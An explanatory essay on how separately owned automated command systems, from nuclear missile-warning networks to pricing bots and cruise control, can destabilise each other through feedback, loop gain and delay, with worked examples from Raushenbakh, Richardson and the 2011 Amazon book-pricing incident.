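# Stability of Coupled Automated Command Systems Run by Separate Parties

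## What stability means when two command systems react to each other

A command system is a set of sensors, decision rules and means of action that turns observations into orders, with or without human approval. Missile-warning networks and share-trading programs are both examples. Most command systems settle down after a disturbance. But when two systems belong to different owners and each reacts to the other's actions, they can push each other further and further from rest, even if each is steady alone and neither contains a fault.

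The mathematics behind this problem began with H. S. Black's 1927 feedback amplifier at Bell Telephone Laboratories, but it was applied to rival states much later. *Breakthrough* (Gromyko and Hellman, 1988), a book on the risk of nuclear war that US and Soviet scientists began together in 1984, includes contributions that treat the two countries' nuclear forces as one interacting system. The control theorist Boris Raushenbakh argued that two stable systems, A and B, can make an unstable system "A+B". The political scientist Paul Bracken wrote of "a single gigantic nuclear system", and the computer scientist Alan Borning pointed out that nobody could test warning systems under the conditions that mattered most.

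Their work leaves open three questions that now apply well beyond nuclear weapons. How does instability arise between systems that are each stable alone? How often has it happened in practice? And what can anyone guarantee about the pair if no one controls both systems? A guarantee here means a proof that the pair stays within stated limits whenever stated conditions hold.

### A command system as a cycle

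Engineers describe a controlled system as a loop of sensing, computation and actuation. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a textbook on feedback, treats this loop as the central concept in control. The US missile-warning system illustrates each stage.

Sensing starts in orbit, where satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System watch for missile launches worldwide. Ground radars then track any missiles that follow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The equipment is still changing. In October, Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the US Space Force had retired the last two satellites of the 1970s generation.

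The deciding stage is partly automatic. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that software compares the incoming data with preset thresholds, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, and generates an alert when the data exceed them. In the US system, readings from at least two independent kinds of sensor, typically infrared satellites and radar, have to agree first. Officers at command centres then check the alert against further sources, and if it passes these checks they bring the president into an emergency conference.

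A command system acts by sending orders to bombers, submarines and missile silos. Very few of the possible orders are orders to fire. Commanders can also send crews to their aircraft, move bombers to other airfields or put missile units on higher alert. These smaller steps matter a great deal for stability because the other side can detect them and may count them as evidence of a coming attack.

US policy keeps a human "in the loop" for any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the president is still part of the command system as defined above. The information that reaches the president has passed through automatic filters, and the quickest options are war plans prepared in advance. A person can refuse to go on where a program would continue. How much this helps depends on how much time the person has and how good the information is.

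### Stability and gain

A system is stable if it responds to a small disturbance with a limited reaction and returns to rest when the disturbance ends. For example, a stable warning system that detects an unexplained flash may switch on extra sensors, but it switches them off again once the flash turns out to be harmless.

Gain is the size of a system's response divided by the size of what it responds to. If one side makes ten unusual bomber flights and the other responds with five of its own, the gain is 0.5. If it responds with twenty, the gain is 2.

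Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, in *Input–Output Stability*, a chapter in an engineering handbook, build their formal definition of stability on this idea. In the simplest case a system with input *u* and output *y* is stable if there is a fixed number γ such that

‖y‖ ≤ γ ‖u‖

for every possible input, where the bars stand for the size of a signal over its whole course up to any given moment. The output may be larger than the input, but only by a constant factor.

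"Size" can be measured in several ways, and the choice affects whether a system counts as stable. The peak is the largest value the signal reaches. The energy measure is the square root of the integral of the squared signal over time. An alert rule that goes up to the level of the worst event so far and never comes down is stable by the peak measure, with a gain of 1, because its response never exceeds the largest disturbance. It is unstable by the energy measure, because even a brief disturbance produces a response that lasts forever, and the energy of that response grows without limit. For forces on alert, coming down again matters as much as not going too high, and a stability proof that uses only the peak doesn't show that they will come down.

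### Coupling, delay and feedback

Coupling is the link by which one system's actions become another system's inputs. Two or more coupled systems, considered as one, form a combined system. The link need not be deliberate. Between nuclear powers, it consists of the satellites, radars and listening posts with which each side watches the other. Between firms, it is often a price. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that deal with each other across organisations, describes many shopping agents that all choose the cheapest supplier. The rush of orders leads that supplier to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest, which then raises its price too. The market connects the agents even though they may never exchange a message.

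Delay is the time between an event and the other system's response to it. In the nuclear case, missile flight time limits how much delay a government can tolerate. A Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority gives a flight time of around 30 minutes from Russian territory to the United States, and perhaps half that for missiles from submarines close to the coast. If the president wants to fire before the attack damages US forces or the command system, detection, assessment, decision and launch have to fit into that time. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide.

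Critics of prompt launch say that such haste could turn a false alarm into a war. Its defenders reply that the president can wait, since submarines would probably survive a first strike, and that no president is likely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. The defenders are right that the ten-minute limit applies to one particular choice, and most responses to danger signs face no such deadline. But a longer delay also has a drawback, because a system that acts on old observations responds to a situation that may already have passed, and it can keep pushing after the reason for pushing has gone.

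A feedback loop forms when a system's output returns to it as input through a chain of effects. Martin (1997), in *An Introduction to Feedback*, uses a thermostat to explain correcting feedback, which works against the initial change. When the room cools, the thermostat turns on the furnace, the radiators warm up and the temperature rises again. A savings account shows reinforcing feedback, which adds to the initial change. At 5 per cent a year, $1,000 earns $50 in the first year and $52.50 in the second, because the first year's interest also earns interest. The sum doubles in a little more than fourteen years. Engineers call reinforcing feedback "positive" and correcting feedback "negative", but Martin notes that these labels do not mean one is better than the other.

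Correcting feedback is not always safe. If the radiators are slow, the furnace keeps heating them after the room is warm enough, and the temperature overshoots. Reinforcing feedback can stay bounded if each trip round the loop adds less than the one before by a fixed proportion, because the additions then sum to a finite total.

### Open and closed loops

A loop is closed when its effects return to where they started and open when there is a break somewhere. Martin's example of an open chain is a person who puts on a sweater because the room is cold. The sweater doesn't change the room's temperature, so the chain of effects stops there.

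The same distinction applies to two command systems. Suppose state B tests some equipment, and system A registers the test as a danger sign and raises the readiness of A's forces. If system B cannot detect the change in readiness, the loop is open. The test ends, the danger sign disappears and A's forces stand down. If system B can detect the change, the loop is closed, because the change is an input to B and B's response becomes a new input to A.

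A small calculation shows how much this can change. Suppose a disturbance of size 1 reaches system A for three rounds and then stops. A and B each respond with exactly as much activity as they observe, so each has a gain of 1 and is stable alone. In the closed loop, A observes the outside disturbance plus B's activity from the previous round.

| Round | Outside disturbance | A's activity, loop open | A's activity, loop closed |
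|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Both systems follow the same rules in both columns. A is stable when the loop is open, but when the loop is closed, its activity rises throughout the disturbance and stays high afterward because each system is then responding only to the other.

Teel and colleagues state the general result that two systems can each be stable alone and yet unstable when coupled. The coupled system can also be stable when one of its parts is not. For example, a bicycle without a rider soon falls over, but a child who has learned to correct its sway keeps it upright. Knowing that two systems react to each other is therefore not enough to tell whether they will be stable together.

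Testing a command system alone leaves the loop open, because the testers feed in a recorded or simulated series of events that does not change in response to the system. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) illustrates what such a test can miss, using two AI agents that adjust the settings of one mobile network. Each agent lowers its own setting when the other's goes up. Two such reversals cancel out, so the loop as a whole is reinforcing. The network's shared capacity limit did not oscillate when either agent ran alone. When both acted directly on the network, the limit moved again during a second, independent cycle of load in three of five runs, by 2, 2 and 6 units of radio capacity. Five runs are few, but no number of tests on one agent alone would have revealed this movement.

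### What separate ownership changes

If one company owns both systems, keeping them stable is mostly an ordinary engineering problem. Its engineers can connect the two, watch what happens and lower the gain of either. Separate parties cannot do this. A party here is a state, firm or person that designs and runs its own system and cannot dictate the design of the other's.

The 2012 article *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* uses the term "coalitions of systems" for software systems that have separate owners and no overall design authority. No one can control the members of a coalition from the centre, and any owner may alter or replace a system without asking the others. The article's main example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 600 points in about ten minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The trading programs involved belonged to competing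 firms that guarded their information from one another. The crash resulted from interactions between the programs that their owners had not foreseen, not from a software bug.

The lack of a joint test is perhaps the hardest of these conditions to overcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises those who deploy several AI agents to test for behaviour that emerges from their interaction, even if evaluators have already judged each agent safe. This advice is sound for a firm that controls all the agents, but two hostile general staffs cannot follow it without showing each other how their warning systems work. Even if they ran such a test once, the result would hold only until one of them changed its software.

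The relationship between separate parties affects what they can do about the problem. Rivals such as nuclear powers have reason to conceal their systems and sometimes to deceive the other side's sensors. Competing firms also keep secrets, but they usually operate under the same laws and often on the same exchange, which can impose rules on all of them. Strangers may have nothing to hide, but the owners of two shopping agents, for example, don't think to look for a problem because they don't know that their agents are affecting each other.

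The two systems also have no shared off switch. Either party can break the feedback loop by shutting down its own system. But to do this, a government that fears an attack would have to stop watching its opponent, or stop reacting to what it sees, when both seem most necessary.

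## How two cautious alert systems can drive each other to war

Raushenbakh made his argument in "Computer War", a chapter of Gromyko and Hellman's book. He was a professor of control at the Moscow Physical-Technical Institute and had worked on the flight control of Soviet spacecraft. His immediate worry was weapons in orbit, some of which would deliver their energy in a fraction of a second. Governments could not receive a warning, decide and pass on an order in that time, so they would have to leave the decision to computers. He expected something similar on the ground if either country adopted launch on warning, the policy of firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before it arrives.

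Raushenbakh assumed that the hardware on both sides never fails and the software contains no errors, though he admitted that this was improbable. This ruled out the faults people usually had in mind when they feared that computers might start a war. The only mistakes he allowed were planning mistakes, which arise because each side's designers know too little about the other's system. If a war can still start under these conditions, better engineering on either side is not enough to prevent one.

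### The six danger signs

A danger sign is an observation that a command system counts as evidence of a coming attack. Raushenbakh imagined designers who set the critical number at six simultaneous danger signs and make the response grow step by step as the count rises toward six.

| Danger signs at the same time | Response of system A |
|---|---|
| 1 | More observation, such as switching on extra tracking systems |
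| 2 | Slow support work that prepares the system for action |
| 3 | Intermediate readiness |
| 4 | Full readiness |
| 5 | Non-nuclear military action, such as destroying some of B's satellites |
| 6 | Nuclear war |

He offered the table as an illustration and expected real programs to be more complicated. But he thought any sensible design would likewise strengthen its response as signs accumulated and weaken it as they disappeared. A single odd reading would lead A to war only if A registered five more signs while the first was still present.

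System A is therefore stable on its own. Raushenbakh remarked that keeping the response in proportion to the sign looks like a safety valve against accidental war. The designers of system B face the same problem and would probably build a similar system.

### Closing the loop

In Raushenbakh's account, each system can also detect what the other does. A stray signal unrelated to B reaches system A, and A takes its first mild precaution. B detects the precaution and takes one of its own. A now counts two danger signs, the stray signal and B's activity, so it goes up a step, and B follows.

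He told this in words. Putting numbers on it takes one more assumption, which is that every level one side climbs shows the other side exactly one new danger sign. Each system then stands at the level that matches its count:

A's level = stray signal + B's level in the previous exchange

B's level = A's level

The table below gives the levels of A and B, in that order, after each exchange. In all three runs, the stray signal is a single sign. It persists in the first and third runs but stops after exchange 3 in the second. In the third run, each side can detect only half of the other's level, rounded down.

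| Exchange | Signal persists | Signal stops after exchange 3 | Half of each level visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| 5 | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| 6 | 6 (war) | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |

In the first run, A goes from extra observation to nuclear war in six exchanges. One of the six signs comes from the outside world, and the other five come from B's replies to A, all of which follow the table.

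The second run is less dramatic but perhaps more worrying. Both systems stay at level 3 after the stray signal has gone, as the pair in the previous section's calculation did, even though each would lower its alert level at once if the other did.

In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, his chapter of the same book, Bracken described the alerts of 1914 as ratchets that moved Europe towards war step by step and could not run backwards. He was referring to mobilisation plans that nobody could easily reverse. The second run shows that forces can stick at a high level without any such mechanism. Both of Raushenbakh's systems are fully reversible, yet each keeps the other at a high level. If A drops to level 2 against its own rule and waits for one exchange, B will follow, and both can then stay at 2. During that exchange, A has to accept being less ready than its opponent.

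Because the pair never lowers its alert levels by itself, the effects of separate alarms add up. Six stray signals, each lasting a single exchange and arriving years apart, would take A to level 6, just as one long signal would. This can't describe peacetime accurately. US systems alone produced 1,152 "moderately serious false alarms" between 1977 and 1984, according to the editors' summary in Gromyko and Hellman, and none of them set off an escalation to war. At least one of the assumptions behind the first run must therefore have been false most of the time.

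### What the climb depends on

In the third run, only half of each side's alert level is visible to the other, so B counts nothing when A takes its first precaution. B does nothing in response, and A stays at level 1. The same two sets of rules can therefore lead to war or to no escalation, depending on what each side can detect. The next section explains the general condition behind this difference, which concerns loop gain.

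The pair is still dangerous with half visibility. If four stray signs reach A together, A goes to full readiness, B responds with level 2, and A settles at level 5, where it starts destroying satellites. Five stray signs lead to war. With four or fewer, both systems return to rest once the signs disappear, whereas in the one-for-one case the systems never return to rest.

Raushenbakh assumed that each side can detect the operations that come immediately before an attack. That is reasonable for the upper half of his table, and beyond doubt at level 5, since nobody overlooks the loss of a satellite. But his loop has to start at the bottom, with extra observation, which the other side may not notice. Anyone listening can detect a radar that begins to transmit, but an analyst who takes a second look at satellite pictures gives no outward sign. Bracken reported that US and Soviet intelligence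 could by then monitor each other's warning systems, which makes it more likely that some of these early steps were visible, though he did not say which.

Suppose that level 1 is invisible on both sides and that each higher level adds one visible sign. A single stray signal then raises A to level 1, and escalation stops there. Two simultaneous signals raise A to level 2 and B to level 1, and escalation stops because A cannot detect B's extra observation. Three simultaneous signals are enough to keep the escalation going, and A reaches level 6 in four exchanges.

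This is reassuring only if three false signs rarely coincide. In another chapter of Gromyko and Hellman's book, Linn Sennott used the mathematics of waiting lines to calculate how often false alarms overlap. With 144 alarms a year, each taking three and a half minutes to resolve, two would overlap about once in seven years and three about once in 15,000 years. But the calculation treats the alarms as independent, and in a crisis they may not be. By Bracken's account, on one night during the Suez crisis of 1956, four reports with innocent explanations reached the American side together and looked like parts of one Soviet operation. An invisible first step therefore protects the pair well against everyday false alarms but much less well in a crisis.

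A visible precaution provokes the other side only if they take it for a threat. Many military precautions are ambiguous. Moving bombers to other airfields, for example, protects them from a surprise attack, but a government might also do it before launching one. Officials have long understood this problem. In October 1962, British prime minister Harold Macmillan and NATO's supreme commander agreed not to put NATO on alert for fear of provoking the Soviet Union, according to Macmillan's diary, cited in an account of nuclear mishaps from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group. Several of the commander's subordinates raised their alert levels anyway.

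Raushenbakh did not spell out that the escalation also depends on system A counting B's activity as fresh evidence, although B is only reacting to A. If A's software subtracted the part of B's activity that A's own moves had caused, only the one stray signal would remain, and A would stay at level 1. But A's designers would need to know B's rules to do this, and B keeps them secret. The subtraction would also be risky, because an opponent could pass off preparations for an attack as a reaction to A.

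Finally, escalation requires B to answer A's alert by raising its own. B can instead do nothing or back away. Bracken writes that in April 1978 the United States dispersed some bombers after two Soviet submarines came unusually close to its east coast, and the submarines soon moved back out. The American response was visible and could have looked like a threat, but the Soviet reply reduced the tension. One peacetime case is weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis. Bracken thought that isolated incidents were manageable and that the danger lay in high states of alert, when headquarters would be flooded with reports and many of the usual checks would be gone.

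### Systems that ignore small signs

Designers might try to prevent the climb by having their systems disregard minor signs. Raushenbakh considered the extreme case, a system that ignores the other side's preparations but launches a nuclear attack as soon as it detects an incoming one. Engineers call this all-or-nothing response "bang-bang control". A simple thermostat uses it to run a furnace either fully or not at all.

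If both systems do nothing detectable below a threshold, they prevent gradual escalation, because neither side gives the other anything to react to. Choosing the threshold is difficult. Raushenbakh supposed that designers know five signs that together reliably identify an attack, and asked what the system should do when only three or four appear. The missing signs may mean that there is no attack, that the opponent is hiding something, or that a real attack looks different from the one the designers imagined. The designers have to decide in software how the system will respond, probably years before it faces such a case.

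To illustrate their choice, suppose that each of the five signs has an 80 per cent chance of appearing in a real attack and a 10 per cent chance in a harmless incident, independently of the others.

| Launch threshold | Chance of failing to respond to a real attack | Chance of launching in a harmless incident |
|---|---|---|
| 3 signs | 6% | about 1 in 120 |
| 4 signs | 26% | about 1 in 2,200 |
| 5 signs | 67% | 1 in 100,000 |

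With a hundred harmless incidents a year, a system with a threshold of three of the five signs would start a mistaken war about every 14 months. Raising the threshold to four would reduce this to about once every 22 years, and raising it to five would reduce it to once in a thousand years. But a system that waits for all five signs would fail to respond to two out of three real attacks.

In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described the same choice with the example of a warning system that may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. More money and ingenuity can presumably reduce both errors, but for a given budget, stricter criteria against one error generally mean looser criteria against the other.

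Another weakness of a fixed threshold is that the same signs mean different things at different times. Suppose, using the invented numbers again, that in quiet years one incident in 10,000 is a real attack. When four signs appear, the probability of an attack is about 8 per cent. If a political crisis raises that rate to one in 100, the same four signs imply a probability of about 90 per cent. A threshold that suits one of these situations is badly wrong for the other. The designers could let the threshold move with the political situation, but the system would then be most ready to fire during crises, when harmless military activity is also most common.

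The signs are less clear-cut than either of Raushenbakh's designs requires. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from bidt, a Bavarian institute that studies digital technology, notes that brightness and size run on a continuous scale between "applies" and "does not apply". Someone therefore has to choose a cut-off for each sign before the system can count any of them. bidt concludes that even AI systems cannot always decide correctly from such data, and that staff would hardly have time to check the result. Both conclusions seem broadly right. Even software that makes full use of vague data can't supply information that the sensors never collected.

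All-or-nothing control also allows a single large false alarm on the other side to start a war without any gradual escalation. Suppose system A launches at four signs and does nothing visible before that, while system B still follows the six-step table. If four harmless events then mislead B, it goes to full readiness. B's designers consider this a precaution, two levels short of war, but A counts four signs and launches. Raushenbakh expected real software to mix the two kinds of response, and he stated that "analysis shows" the mixture would not change his conclusions. The chapter doesn't give that analysis, though this example is consistent with his claim.

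### Related arguments and Raushenbakh's conclusion

The idea that two cautious parties can frighten each other into war predates Raushenbakh's chapter. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether each side's fear of what the other fears could act as a "multiplier" on a small initial chance of attack, even when both are rational. In Schelling's argument, the fear grows as each side reasons about the other, even if neither moves a bomber. Raushenbakh's systems react only to what they detect, so hiding one's precautions would break the feedback loop between them. Hiding precautions would not stop the fear Schelling describes from growing, and might make it worse if the other side assumed that something was going on out of view.

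The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes nearly the same sequence as Raushenbakh, except that when one side detects the other's response, this tends to confirm the original false alarm. In Raushenbakh's version, the response is only one more sign. Confirmation would be worse because it would make the officers checking the first alarm less likely to dismiss it.

The Moscow publisher Progress issued the book in Russian, so Soviet readers could follow the argument at the same time as American ones. Direct replies seem scarce. Bracken and Sennott refer to the chapter in their own contributions and rely on its reasoning without testing it. Control theorists in Russia went on to study related problems, for example in *A model of the cold war and optimal response* (Blok, Kalyuzhnyĭ and Panasov, 1992) and *On the stable dynamics of strategic weapons of a "multipolar world"* (Matrosov and Kosov,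 1996). *High Degree Of Alert Of Nuclear Arms And Accident As A Factor* (Arbatov, Belous and colleagues, 2001) returned to unintended war but focused on accidents, the kind of cause that Raushenbakh had deliberately left out.

Raushenbakh concluded that neither party can guarantee "reasonable" behaviour of the combined system. He based this on a result from control theory, cited from an American textbook, that joining two stable systems "frequently entails instability". He added that rivals design their systems separately and in secret, so the first joint test may be a military confrontation. The textbook result allows for stable pairs, such as the one in the run with half visibility, which holds steady against a small disturbance. The book's editors went further than Raushenbakh, writing that the second country "has no choice but to step up its readiness". His claim is better read as one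 about what each side can know. A's designers may happen to have built one half of a stable pair, but they can't find this out by studying their own half.

He ended by condemning any military strategy that would force the use of computers to override human reaction time. The worked runs don't require a computer, though. Officers who answered every new sign with one more precaution would climb through the same alert levels in the same order, but more slowly, which would give someone a chance to ask whether the other side was only responding to them.

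## How strongly and how quickly each side responds

In the worked runs of Raushenbakh's table, one stray sign led to war when each side could detect the other's full alert level, and to almost nothing when each could detect only half of it. The outcomes differed because of the loop gain, which is the product of the gains of all the systems around a loop. The loop gain is 1 × 1 = 1 with full visibility, because each side answers one step with one step, and roughly 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with half visibility.

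Suppose a lasting disturbance makes A respond with one unit of activity. B's answer leads A to add a further amount L, the loop gain. B's answer to that leads A to add L², and so on. If L is below 1, the total is finite:

1 + L + L² + L³ + … = 1 / (1 − L)

A loop gain of 0.25 raises A's final response to a third above its first. A loop gain of 0.5 doubles the first response, 0.9 multiplies it by ten and 0.99 by a hundred. At a loop gain of 1, each trip round the loop adds as much as the one before, so the response climbs until it reaches the top of the table. Above 1, each trip adds more than the last. A pair with a loop gain of 0.9 is stable by the definition used so far, but its owners would probably still be concerned about the tenfold increase.

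### Two stable systems that grow together

Two short equations are enough to prove the textbook result from Teel and colleagues that stable parts can make an unstable whole. Let x and y be the activity of A and B above their normal levels, and let x′ and y′ be the rates at which these change:

x′ = −x + ky

y′ = −y + kx

The terms −x and −y pull each system back to rest, and k is the strength with which each reacts to the other. If B stays at rest, y is zero and A's activity simply decays. The same holds for B if A stays at rest. Adding the two equations, and then subtracting one from the other, shows what the pair does:

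(x + y)′ = (−1 + k)(x + y)

(x − y)′ = (−1 − k)(x − y)

The difference between the two systems always shrinks to zero, so they end up at the same level. Their sum has a growth rate of −1 + k, so it shrinks if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1, even though each system's own tendency to return to rest is unchanged.

Suppose time is measured in days. Either system alone loses half its activity in about 17 hours. With k = 0.9, the pair takes about seven days to lose half, and with k = 1.1, its activity doubles in about seven days. The two cases are hard to tell apart after one day, when activity has fallen by 10 per cent in the first and risen by 11 per cent in the second. After a month, the first pair is almost inactive, while the second is twenty times as active as at the start.

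A pair can also be stable when one system is unstable on its own, as with the child steering the bicycle. One example is x′ = x − 3y for A and y′ = −2y + 2x for B. A grows without limit on its own, but the two systems settle when connected, because any rise in x raises y, which pushes x back down.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

Between the world wars the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote down a more general version of the first pair to describe rival nations that arm against each other:

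x′ = ky − ax + g

y′ = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two nations' armaments. The reaction terms k and l describe how strongly each nation arms in answer to the other. The restraint terms a and b stand for the cost and fatigue that hold each nation back. The constants g and h are grievances or ambitions, which would lead a nation to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. Richardson showed that the race settles at a resting point if

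ab > kl

that is, if the restraint terms multiplied together exceed the reaction terms multiplied together. This is the loop-gain condition in another form. If B's armaments stayed fixed, A's would settle at k/a units for each unit of B's, plus a constant, so k/a is A's gain. B's gain is l/b. Their product is below 1 exactly when ab exceeds kl.

Grievances raise the level at which a stable race settles, but they cannot make it unstable, because they do not appear in the condition. A race can be stable even when one nation overreacts, provided the other underreacts enough. With a = 0.2, b = 0.3, k = 0.1 and l = 0.4, all per year, B's gain is 1.33 and A's is 0.5, so the loop gain is 0.67 and the race settles. If A's government then doubles its reaction, k, to 0.2, the loop gain becomes 1.33 and the race runs away. B has changed nothing, and A's gain is only 1, so A is matching B's arms one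 for one and could fairly call its policy moderate.

The equations are also hard to test, because with those numbers they predict slow change. A departure from the resting point takes about 16 years to halve in the stable case and about 19 years to double in the unstable case. Before anyone could tell the two cases apart, any real rivalry will have seen new weapons, new governments and probably a recession.

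Richardson's own test used the military budgets from 1909 to 1913 of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. If both alliances have the same coefficients, the yearly increase in the combined budgets should rise in a straight line with the combined budgets themselves. It did, almost exactly, and the slope implied that spending above a base of about £194 million was doubling roughly every year. However, the fit rests on only four yearly increases, and adding the budgets together hides who reacted to whom. Two alliances that ignored each other's budgets and both armed because of the Balkan wars could have produced much the same line.

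Later statistical tests gave mixed results. In the Cold War, US and Soviet spending often followed each country's own previous budget more closely than it followed the rival's, and estimates of the reaction terms changed with the period and the data. The equations fit India and Pakistan better. These results don't affect the stability condition, which follows from the equations by algebra, but they cast doubt on the assumption that governments set budgets by a fixed rule. Richardson had said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", which is a good description of a program that runs unattended but a poor one of a finance ministry.

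### The booksellers' programs

In April 2011, two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were using programs that set their prices based on each other's. Each had listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out both pricing rules from the prices he saw and described them in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), now kept in the AI Incident Database. About once a day, profnath's program set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

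Each rule makes sense alone. The first keeps profnath just below the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy at all and was counting on its better customer ratings, so it needed a margin to buy the book elsewhere if an order came in. Against a rival with a fixed price, either program would have changed its price once and stopped. Together they had a loop gain of

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

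so each round raised both prices by nearly 27 per cent. On the second day of watching, Eisen recorded bordeebook's price at $3,536,675.57. It peaked at $23,698,655.93. The number of rounds between those two prices is

ln(23,698,655.93 / 3,536,675.57) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 1.902 / 0.2378 ≈ 8.0

The result is within a fraction of a per cent of a whole number, which confirms that the same two rules applied throughout. The same calculation gives ten rounds if it starts from bordeebook's price on the first day, which was $2,198,177.95 according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011).

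Something outside the loop ended the climb. The price peaked on 18 April, and profnath's price fell to $106.23 the next day. Eisen concluded that somebody had noticed, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) names profnath as the one who did. Bordeebook's price then dropped to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's, so its program was still following its old rule. Resetting a runaway pair without lowering the loop gain restarts the climb from a lower level. Unless profnath had also changed its rule, both prices would have passed a million dollars again after about 39 rounds.

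A loop gain below 1 would not have produced a sensible price either. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, each round would have cut the price by about a third of a per cent. The price would have drifted toward zero, because neither rule takes account of what the book is worth. The pair would have been stable in the mathematical sense, but no seller wants a price near zero.

### Delay in a correcting loop

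So far the size of the response has decided everything. In correcting loops, its timing can matter just as much. Suppose two coastguards fly drones over the same strait, and each has a program that tries to keep its own number level with the other's. Let x be the gap between the two numbers. Each program closes the gap at a rate of 0.25 per minute, so together they close it at k = 0.5 per minute. Both, however, work from a picture that is d minutes old:

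x′(t) = −k x(t − d)

Without delay, the gap shrinks smoothly and never changes sign. With delay, the outcome depends on k times d. If this product is below π/2 (about 1.57), the gap may swing back and forth, but the swings die out. If it is above π/2, the swings grow. With k at 0.5, a delay of 2 minutes gives a product of 1, so the swings die out, while a delay of 4 minutes gives 2, so they grow. In the table, both cases start from a steady gap of ten drones.

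| | 2-minute delay | 4-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| First overshoot | −5 after 4 minutes | −15 after 6 minutes |
| Second overshoot | 2.4 after 9 minutes | 21 after 14 minutes |
| Third overshoot | −1.1 after 13 minutes | −29 after 21 minutes |

In both cases the gap closes after two minutes. With the 4-minute delay, both programs keep correcting for another four minutes because their pictures still show the gap. By then they have created a larger gap in the opposite direction, which they correct in the same way. Right at the limit, the picture lags a quarter of a cycle behind events, so the programs push hardest when the true gap is zero.

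The drone example also shows another way two stable systems can form an unstable one. If only one coastguard runs its program and the other keeps a fixed number of drones in the air, k is 0.25. With the 4-minute delay, k times d is 1 and the swings die out, so either program would pass this test alone. Switching on both programs doubles k and takes the pair over the limit, even though both act to close the same gap and neither ever responds to a provocation with a larger one.

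Responding more slowly or observing sooner can restore stability. At k = 0.5, the pair stays stable with a delay of up to about 3.1 minutes. With a 4-minute delay, it is stable if the two programs together close less than 39 per cent of the gap per minute.

### Delay in a reinforcing loop

Raushenbakh's alert systems form a reinforcing loop, and there delay works differently. Put a delay into the reactions of the first pair:

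x′(t) = −x(t) + k y(t − d)

y′(t) = −y(t) + k x(t − d)

The pair is still stable if k is below 1 and unstable if k is above 1, whatever the delay. When both systems rise together at a rate r, the equations require

r + 1 = k e^(−rd)

If k is above 1, the right side is larger than the left at r = 0. As r increases, the left side rises and the right side falls toward zero, so the two are equal at some positive growth rate. If k is below 1, the right side is too small for any r of zero or more, and the same comparison of sizes rules out growing swings. When an opponent's level is rising, outdated information shows it as lower than it is, so the response is weaker than it would otherwise be but still upward.

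What delay does change is the pace. With k = 1.5 and time in minutes, the pair doubles its activity at these intervals:

| Delay in each reaction | Time to double |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 19 minutes |

Six doublings take a little over eight minutes without delay and almost two hours with a delay of ten minutes. The end state is the same, but in the slower case somebody could telephone the other side. The six exchanges that led to war in Raushenbakh's table would take twelve minutes at two minutes each and a full day at four hours each. Weapons that strike within a fraction of a second worried him so much because they would leave people no time to intervene, even though they would not raise the loop gain.

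That time helps only if someone is watching. The booksellers' loop was slow, taking about a day per round. If profnath's price started near $106.23, the price it later returned to, the loop had run about 41 rounds before Eisen's laboratory came across it at $1.7 million.

Delay has a drawback in a reinforcing loop too, because it slows the fall in activity as well as the rise. With k = 0.5, the pair loses half its activity in 1.4 minutes without delay and in about five minutes with a four-minute delay. Real command systems also contain both kinds of loop. One side's alert provokes the other's, while recall orders and messages of reassurance counteract the rise. Slowing all communications would give people more time in the first loop but make the second less reliable, so it would be hard to say in advance whether it would make a crisis safer.

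### Cars that brake harder than the car in front

The best measurements of how responses build up between separately owned systems come from road traffic. Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the car ahead and adjusts speed to keep a set time gap. Each car in a line reacts to the one in front and almost nothing travels back, so the line is a chain rather than a loop. The gains still multiply along the chain, so if every car brakes 20 per cent harder than the car ahead, the tenth follower brakes about six times as hard as the leader. Engineers call a line "string stable" if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car.

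A car can follow the one ahead well and still fail this test. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) analyzes a simple model in which a car moves toward the speed that suits its current gap. If T is the time gap and τ is the time the car takes to adjust, one car behind a steady leader settles down for any positive T and τ, but a line of cars is string stable only if T is at least 2τ. A car that needs 0.8 seconds to adjust must therefore keep a gap of at least 1.6 seconds. At one second, its own driver would notice nothing wrong, but the car would pass on a stronger disturbance to the driver behind.

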